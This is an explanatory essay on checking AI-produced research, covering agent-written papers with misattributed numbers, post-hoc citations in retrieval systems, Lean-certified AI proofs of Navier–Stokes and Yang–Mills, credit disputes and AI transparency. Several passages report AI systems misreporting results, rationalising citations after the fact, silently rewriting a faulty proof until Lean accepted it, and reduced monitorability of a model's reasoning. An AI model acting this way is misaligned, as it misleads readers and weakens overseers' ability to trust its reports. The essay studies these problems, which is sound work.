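When AI agents run experiments and write papers about them, the evidence for a number in such a paper should be in the agent's own result files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked whether it was there.

In a public benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each tried to write a follow-up to each of fifteen recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also one of the nine agents, judged the 135 submissions, and only 21 passed its check of research integrity. Most of the problems it recorded were mismatches between the paper and the work. One paper, for instance, reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The judge hardly ever recorded overt cheating, such as writing a desired value directly into the code, even though commentators tend to call integrity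 failures fabrication.

The benchmark's organisers had published the agents' complete working files, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could check where individual numbers came from. They sampled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each one, an annotator saw the sentence or table cell in the paper and the three best-matching entries in the result files, and could open other files. A number counted as traceable if an entry gave that value for the same quantity, measured in the same experiment on the same model. It counted as having the wrong source if the value appeared only for a different quantity, experiment or model.

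Of the 256 numbers, 45 turned out not to be results, for example because they were settings. Among the other 211, 158 were traceable, 47 had the wrong source, and for 6 the annotators could find no source at all. So of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. Some of them were:

| Number in the paper | What it was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
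| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An average error over three runs | The result of a single run, or a different kind of error |
| A factor of 1.57 for extra quantum operations | The time a step took, 1.57 seconds |

The researchers deliberately sampled many numbers that their software had already matched to a source, so 53 in 211 is not a failure rate. After reweighting to correct for this, their results suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of the reported results in the sampled papers lacked proper support. The same correction lowers the share of unsupported numbers that had the wrong source from 89 to 81 per cent.

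The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and an agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

An invented number is comparatively easy to catch if it has enough digits, because a search of the files will usually fail to find it. A search will find a misattributed number, though, because it appears elsewhere in the files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues simply searched for each value, they found a match for 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. A misattributed number can also look plausible to an expert, since it often comes from a similar experiment and has the right order of magnitude.

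A useful check therefore has to establish that the number belongs to the result the paper describes. The researchers wrote a program that compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels of each matching entry in the files. Let *C* be the set of meaningful words around the number and *E* the set of words in the entry's label and file name. The score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

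where the vertical bars stand for the number of words in a set. If the sentence has 8 such words, the entry has 5 and they share 3, there are 10 different words in all, and the score is 3/(√10 × √8), or about 0.34. The program requires at least 0.12. It then repeats the calculation with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 in place of 0.8749, and certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than every one of these decoys. The decoys guard against a made-up number that happens to match an entry with a suitable label.

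In one paper, the program certified 0.8749 as an entropy in bits because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". In another, the value 0.1000 occurred 24 times, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11.

The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those (92 per cent) traceable. Of the 126 it left uncertified, 80 were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence that a number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. All 19 were real values from the wrong source.

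The program could process 99 submissions that contained suitable numbers. In these, it certified on average 76 per cent of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 63 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and between 8 and 17 per cent from each of the other seven agents. Astra's figure is based on only four papers. Claude Opus 5.5 had done well with the benchmark's judge, but the program certified only 14 per cent of its numbers. This may be because the judge examined only two or three headline numbers per paper and the agent reported those correctly.

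The share of misattributed numbers could be quite different elsewhere, because all of these results come from one benchmark. Both annotators also belonged to the research team, although they did not see the program's verdicts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier test, MLR-Bench, which reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected. Pass rates also depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 rejudged 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same 30.

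They recommend that software insert each value into the paper directly from the result file, so that the agent doesn't have to retype it. They expect this would prevent most of the misattribution they found. It would also give the reader the derivation line that PROV allows but ordinary logs cannot supply.

### Citing after the fact

So far a citation has counted as good if the source supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such a citation correct, but calls it faithful only if the model also retrieved the document and the document affected what the model wrote.

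Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. It has retrieved two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising the city's nightlife. If the model cites the first, the citation is correct. But the model may have drawn the answer from its training and selected a matching document afterwards, which they call post-rationalisation. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting documents in a separate step.

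The researchers also tested whether a model that cites as it writes does the same. They used Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents, and gave it questions people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. From its answers they took short phrases that carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each phrase to the end of a different passage. The phrase alone gave that passage no information that would answer the question. They then asked the question again and, where the model repeated the statement, recorded whether it now cited the altered passage.

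The model cited the doctored passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was chosen at random. The rate rose to 57 per cent when the model had previously rated the passage as relevant without citing it, and was 55 per cent when it had cited the passage for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. This overstates the result, because the figure measures how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model could also have taken its answer from the right passage and then added a citation to the doctored one because the words matched. The experiment does establish that matching words were often enough to produce a citation, at least in one model from 2024.

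If the cited evaluation supports the 30 per cent figure, it is evidence for that figure whether or not the model used it. Faithfulness therefore makes little difference for a single statement that the official or the epidemiologist has checked, but it matters more for the summary as a whole. A system that generates a conclusion first and then searches for sources that agree with it will tend to find some, and nothing in that process leads it to cite those that disagree. All six citations in the official's summary could be correct even if most of the research contradicts its conclusion.

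### Checking claim by claim

Checking thousands of citations by hand takes too long, so developers automate the work. A program splits the text into separate claims, retrieves the passages most likely to be relevant to each one, and compares them with the claim. It can do this by simply matching words or by using a language model to judge whether the passages support the claim.

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system from the Australian science agency CSIRO that uses a language model to extract data from scientific papers into a table. Each cell is a small claim about a paper. SCILIRE compares the cell with the paper's text by fuzzy string matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are character by character, and displays the strength of the match. The user can also see the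 three paragraphs that best match the cell in a keyword search, with the shared words in bold.

A common way to calculate such a match is to double the number of characters that agree in order and divide by the combined length of both texts. "Cut admissions by 30 per cent" and "cut admissions by 13 per cent" each have 29 characters, 28 of which match in order, so they score 56/58, or 97 per cent, although the figures are very different. "Hospital stays fell by almost a third" would score far lower, although it means nearly the same as the first phrase. A strong match is therefore a reason to read the paragraph, since the score can't show whether the two texts mean the same thing.

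Matching each cell separately also misses an error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues often found, in which a row combines the patients from one experiment with the result of another. Every value in such a row may appear in the paper. Bölücü and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring whole rows in their benchmark. On 180 papers, SCILIRE averaged about 23 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Two commercial tools, Elicit and SciSpace, scored below 6 in this comparison, which SCILIRE's developers ran.

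SCILIRE leaves the decision to the scientists who use it. In four case studies, they changed between 7 and 35 per cent of the values in the first round. Once the system could use their corrections as examples, they changed between 3 and 25 per cent. The share fell in three of the projects and rose in the fourth. They spent between 3 and 13 minutes on each paper. These scientists were specialists working on their own subjects, so the official could not expect to do as well.

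Even with better matching, checking claim by claim cannot find what the text leaves out. If eight studies had evaluated home visits and the summary omitted the two that found no effect, every remaining sentence could pass, and recall and precision could both be 100 per cent. Omissions are common in practice. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that chatbot answers were often incomplete or lacked context even when they did not spread false information, and Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, makes a similar point about chatbots that get the facts right. To find an omission, a checker has to search for evidence that the summary does not mention, which means repeating much of the review.

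Statements that combine several sources are hard to check for a different reason. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July and answered 12,210. The arithmetic is correct, but the result includes the people who arrived on 1 August. A program that searches the sources for 12,210 will not find it and will flag the answer. It could also flag a correct figure, which might not appear in any source either. A checker that accepts calculated figures has to redo the calculation and check which days each number covers.

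Finally, the source may be wrong. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave £8.86 as a weekly payment to asylum seekers, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A citation to a page with the old rate would count as correct under every measure described here, and so would a citation to an evaluation that wrongly credited home visits with the effect of a mild winter.

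## AI-made mathematical proofs: what a machine-checked certificate shows

A computer can check a proof written in Lean without citations or any other record of where the proof came from, so mathematics is the hardest test of the claim that validation needs provenance. Since 2025, AI companies have announced several results that bear on this claim.

### How Lean checks a proof

Take a small theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. In Lean, the statement and a proof can look like this:

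```
import Mathlib

theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)

#print axioms p_nonneg
```

Everything between `theorem` and `:=` is the statement. Here *x* is a real number, `hx` is the assumption that *x* is at least −1, and the claim is that the polynomial is not negative. The proof comes after `by` and rewrites the polynomial as (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the product is not negative.

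Words such as `ring` and `linarith` call tactics, programs that fill in the detailed steps of a proof. Lean passes the complete proof to its kernel, a comparatively small program that checks whether each step follows from a permitted rule. The kernel rejects bad steps whether they come from a faulty tactic or from a language model that wrote the whole proof by trial and error. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms.

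People still have to check which axioms those are. The last line of the code makes Lean list them. Most mathematics in Lean rests on the same three, which most mathematicians accept, but an author can add others, and a contradictory axiom would allow a proof of anything. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step. Lean then accepts the file with a warning, and the gap appears in the list of axioms. Anthropic reported that Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about 13 million lines long, used three standard axioms, and it named two independent programs that had checked the proof. Independent checkers are useful because a Lean file can run its own code while Lean processes it, and that code could in principle tamper with the result.

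It is harder to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A text defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such *n* exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation, so *r* is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. In a translation that uses this function, *n* is 0 and *r* is 1, so Lean accepts the claim.

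Errors like this can occur in a definition far from the theorem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the result. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements and could not find a single accurate formalisation. Another found that the AI had proved only what was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

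### From the Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, and nobody objected that the proofs were wrong. But the claim about who had found them was false, and checking all ten proofs in Lean would not have exposed that.

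Another Erdős problem led to a real discovery. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number that grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. Disproving this requires constructing arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

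Outside mathematicians checked the argument. Daniel Litt was among the experts OpenAI consulted, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Unlike Lean, expert readers can judge whether a result matters and explain it to others, and they may recognise an idea from an older paper. But everyone else has to take their word for it, and a company that produces hundreds of proofs won't find enough willing experts to check them all.

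OpenAI's best-known proof came with a paper and Lean code. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and within a finite time the fluid's speed grows without bound although its energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D of the official problem, the two versions in which flows break down. About 10,000 software agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

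The exact formal statement matters a great deal. If the Lean version left out the condition that the force must be smooth, a proof would be easy and worthless, because an infinitely hard push makes a fluid infinitely fast. Once somebody competent has confirmed that the Lean version includes every official condition, nobody has to trust OpenAI or its model about the theorem, because anyone can run the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, while still allowing for further scrutiny.

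### A correct Lean proof of a different argument

In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the proof's certification in Lean does not cover the paper. A reader could easily think it does after reading Howlett's statement, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, that certification "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

The researchers first gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof claims that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative for x ≥ −1. Neither claim is true. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative for x < 1. The researchers asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it. The model returned a correct proof that uses the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

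Lean would have rejected a faithful translation, because `ring` fails when the two sides of an equation differ. But the model had corrected the mistake before Lean checked the proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was sound.

This can happen because AI systems usually formalise a proof by writing a version in Lean and revising it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the reasoning in that version with the original proof. If the original contains a real error, the model can succeed only by departing from the original.

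Bastounis and colleagues found two departures in the Navier–Stokes material. The first concerns Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper, which deals with an equation *NG = F*. Here *F* is a known function that repeats periodically in two directions, and *N* takes the rate of change along one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large the solution, *N*⁻¹*F*, can be:

$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

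The norm with superscript *m* is the largest absolute value reached by a function or any of its derivatives up to order *m*, and *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants. Controlling *m* derivatives of the solution takes *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* in the paper and *m* + 5 in the Lean code.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break *F* into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂), where a larger |*k*| means a higher frequency. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the height of each wave is at most about |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Solving the equation can multiply that height by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by about |*k*|^*m*, so the resulting height is at most about |*k*|^−3. The number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × *r*^−3 = *r*^−2, which is finite. The Lean proof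 uses an auxiliary result that works with |*k*|^−4 instead, so it requires one more derivative of *F*.

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires more of *F* for the same conclusion. *F* is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either version needs, and the calculation gives no reason to doubt the paper's bound. But Lean has not checked that bound.

The reasoning differs more in the second case. At one step in a proof that two flows must be identical, the paper bounds an effect of pressure using only a measure of the size of the difference between the flows. The Lean bound also contains a measure of how quickly that difference varies in space, and its proof combines different inequalities. The researchers could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean one. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about each discrepancy, and it agreed both times after about three minutes.

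They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem could still be true even if the paper contained a mistake, and mathematicians who study the paper to learn its methods would be studying the proof that no computer has checked.

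Some of the paper's broader claims are too strong. Bastounis and colleagues write that formalisation may give no confidence at all in the written argument. But code that closely follows a written lemma is good evidence for that lemma, and two mismatches don't show how many lemmas the code follows. They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible mathematical text, whether a faithful translation exists. In a precise sense, this is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Their proof relies on texts like the one about the smallest *n*, where it can be extremely hard to tell whether a definition refers to anything. Their result rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as the researchers did.

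### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

The night before OpenAI's announcement, mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a related result with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had shown that the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with a lot of help from language models, including OpenAI's. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that Lean played a major role in both projects.

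According to Howlett, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress in the preceding week and then used the same method on the full problem. Buckmaster has said that he does not know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and that he is not accusing anyone. By his account, the pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, throughout the project. When he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions, he got no answer.

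OpenAI confirms part of this. It began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. But it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. OpenAI says it gave all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. It says it concentrated on the problem after its agents had solved a different version of the Euler problem without an external force. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." OpenAI recognises that the pair were first with the forced Euler result.

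The question remains open because, according to Howlett, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI also considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

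The Lean code can't show which account is right, because it would be the same either way. An outsider trusted by both sides could settle much of the dispute by examining OpenAI's records. The dated prompts, including the later ones that passed insights between groups of agents, would show whether the researchers steered the agents towards a forced solution, and when. The agents' 2.7 million messages and the web pages they read would show whether any of the pair's ideas reached them during those 88 hours.

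Training is harder to examine. A search for the pair's names would find nothing in de-identified data, but an auditor could look for unusual formulas and notation from their drafts. The auditor could also compare the two proofs for shared steps that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa never published. Several such steps would make coincidence a less likely explanation. An auditor could not tell from any log how much the rumour contributed, since knowing only that someone has succeeded is a good reason to put 10,000 agents on a problem.

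Outsiders can investigate when the earlier work is already public. Scientific American reported a plagiarism complaint by a mathematician named Miller about an OpenAI paper on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Miller says the paper presents as original an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. Other mathematicians can read both papers and judge whether he is right.

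### What mathematicians want companies to disclose

Mathematicians had begun to discuss rules for using AI before the Navier–Stokes proof. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 asks researchers to disclose their use of AI tools and take responsibility for the correctness of their results, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. It also recommends extra scrutiny for AI-written proofs because their errors can be subtle and hard to spot, as Scientific American reported. It does not exempt formalised proofs, and says the difficulty with them lies in translating between what a computer encodes and what people read. Bastounis and colleagues quote this passage to support their argument.

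On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a sharper declaration. Tao (2026) reproduced the text in a blog post, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The declaration argues that mathematicians solve famous problems mainly to gain understanding, and that AI companies are turning the problems into benchmarks. It says companies rush to announce solutions before anybody has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or cited earlier work. On this view, a true statement with a valid certificate may still be worth little to mathematics if nobody learns anything from it.

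More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, published an explanation of why he had not. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contained two more replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen therefore saw verified machine proofs as an additional tool. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they had not criticised their own profession enough, since universities and journals have long rewarded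 mathematicians for output.

Nguyen's argument works well for someone who needs to know that a theorem is true in order to prove something else, since they lose little if its proof is unreadable. The argument works less well for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof came from people who understood their own parts and could answer questions about them. There may be no such people for a long machine proof.

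On 21 September, OpenAI stated in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Gowers and Hairer both joined. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

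The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. For companies that go on doing so, it sets out what they should publish with each result that no human yet understands:

- the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost
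- an account of how the AI came to work on that problem and, for large releases, how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
- citations to papers that introduced the ideas first, even if the model found them independently
- a Lean version where possible, with a clear statement of how much it covers, and ideally data that link each part of the paper to the corresponding code

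The last item would make mismatches like the one in Lemma 8.6 much easier to find. AGMAI also calls for a challenge file, which is short and contains only the formal statement. A program called comparator matches it against the finished proof, so a mathematician can read the short file carefully and leave the computer to check millions of lines.

Readers most need to know about a model's failures when its results come without Lean code. Suppose a model tries 1,000 problems and solves 100. If it also writes convincing but false proofs for 5 per cent of the other 900, the company will have 145 apparent solutions, and 45 of them, nearly a third, will be wrong. A reader who sees only the 145 papers cannot estimate that share. Lean would reject the 45 false proofs even if nobody knew how many problems the model had tried. Without Lean code, provenance that includes the number of attempts is a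 poor but useful substitute for a check.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. If the figures in the Arabic news site Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* are right, 42 per cent of the proofs had no formal version and only ten manuscripts included the model's chain of thought. In a statement the day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called it a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026).

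### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This time it did not publish the 1,147-page written proof or the Lean code, but gave both to a committee of five physicists under David Gross, who decided to check the material before releasing it.

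The Columbia University physics blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* recorded AGMAI's call for immediate release. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in Lean matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of code. They kept back the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

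On 25 November the committee gave way and released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. In a statement with the release, Douglas and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to prove that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

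Lean had correctly accepted the weaker theorem, but it took physicists to notice that this was not quite the theorem OpenAI had announced. The committee saw the episode as a reason to hold material for a short, fixed period, so that readers receive it together with an account of what it establishes. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from the same Columbia blog, replied that OpenAI had already publicised its claims, so secrecy only prevented knowledgeable people from challenging them. This objection is strong, because the committee could have published the code on the first day with a note that nobody had assessed it, and continued checking.

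People still disagree about what OpenAI has proved. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, an earlier post on the blog, quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that it has only one or what that limit is like. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has the limit 0 if one keeps only the odd-numbered terms and 1 if one keeps only the even-numbered ones. According to the post, OpenAI proved only weak existence, so its claim to have solved part of the prize problem is misleading. The committee's tests concerned whether the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory, so it could pass them and still fall short of what the prize requires. Specialists will have to settle this by comparing the theorem with the prize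 rules, because running the code again would not help.

### What a journalist or funder can conclude from "verified in Lean"

Suppose a company announces that its AI has solved a famous problem and that the proof is "verified in Lean". If someone outside the company has rerun the check, a journalist can safely report that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. She needs to know only which file the checker accepted and which axioms it listed, not the prompts, the model's name or how the AI found the proof. The claim that validation needs provenance is therefore false for this limited conclusion.

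But the headline will usually be about the famous problem, so she has to find out who checked that the formal statement matches it. Ideally this person knows both the field and Lean and does not work for the company. The comparison may be quick for a theorem about whole numbers, but the Yang–Mills committee needed two weeks. She should also ask how much of the result Lean has checked. A proof can depend on published theorems that nobody has formalised, and an announcement may cover several results when only some of them have Lean code.

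The evidence a funder needs depends on what the grant is for. If a project only uses the theorem, the Lean proof and a careful reading of the statement it proves are enough. If the project would develop the methods in the accompanying paper, the funder should ask whether the code follows that paper lemma by lemma and whether any mathematician can explain the argument. If the grant rewards the AI system or its developers for originality, the funder needs a literature search, the prompts and the logs, because Lean would also accept a proof copied from a forgotten paper.

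## Transparency and interpretability for people without technical training

No program can check the health official's summary the way Lean checks a proof, so many people want AI companies to disclose how their systems work. When a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI and two other witnesses in May 2023, everyone seemed to favour transparency. But Meehan (2023) wrote in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* that people often don't know what information they want about a problem, and lack the background to make sense of what they get. She added that companies spend a lot of money on disclosures that often go unread, or hide the important details in the fine print.

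### Four requirements and three disclosures

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that communicating information takes more than disclosing it, because the audience must be able to follow and judge it. She belonged to the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which cites an essay of hers for the view that "mere disclosure of data has very little value per se". The group set four requirements for scientific data. Data must be *accessible*, so that people can readily find them, and *intelligible* to those who want to understand or scrutinise them. They must be *assessable*, so that recipients can judge what kind of claim they are reading, whether the people making it are competent and reliable, and what interests might have influenced them. They must also be *usable*, so that others can reuse them, often for a different purpose.

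Whether data meet these four requirements depends on the audience. According to the Royal Society, preparing data for non-specialists takes far more effort than preparing them for other specialists. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group, puts the cost of preparing data properly at between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding, and adds that information released on a large scale does not usually meet the four requirements.

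The same test works for AI systems. Suppose the company behind the official's summary publishes its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Neither she nor an engineer can learn anything by reading the numbers, but an engineer with enough computing power can use them to run the model, test it on several hundred evidence summaries and publish the error rate. The official would benefit from that test without opening the weights herself.

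A system card is a long document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The official could find the card for GPT-6 Astra, but she would soon come across a phrase like "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", which appears in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Specialists can understand this, but they cannot fully assess the card because some of the results come from OpenAI's internal data.

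A short summary is much easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers Astra in seven numbered points. One reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader without technical training could understand that sentence but not judge it, because the overview does not give the number of flags. A fall from 5,000 to 2,500 would mean something very different from a fall from four to two. Summaries also lose emphasis. OpenAI wrote in the overview that people's ability to monitor Astra's reasoning "has decreased", but according to The Stack, it called the decrease "substantial" in the system card.

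Assessability is the hardest requirement to meet for a lay audience. The Royal Society conceded in a footnote that probably only an expert can judge whether a source is scientifically competent, and that everyone else has to rely on peer review. System cards seldom go through a comparable review before publication.

### Seeing inside a system without power over it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford objected more broadly that people who call for transparency tend to assume that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it, and that anyone who understands it can hold its makers to account.

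People may look inside an AI system and still not understand it, because it consists of people, institutions and data as well as code, and it keeps changing. An official might study a description of the March version but receive a summary from the September version. An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part.

Understanding a system may not give people any power over it either. If the official discovers that the system tends to leave out studies that found no effect, she cannot correct it, and a three-year contract may even prevent her agency from dropping it. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommended examining how the software, the people and the institutions around it work together. Meehan proposed a funded government agency that would commission audits from independent researchers and could fine companies and their leaders.

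Disclosure can still be useful. In the dispute over teenage pregnancy grants, the citations helped because an expert witness could check them and a judge could block the new conditions. The problem arises when companies and legislators stop at disclosure and leave the public to find someone with the expert's knowledge and the judge's authority.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Interpretability is meant to offer more than a general description of a system. Its most appealing form for non-specialists is the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer.

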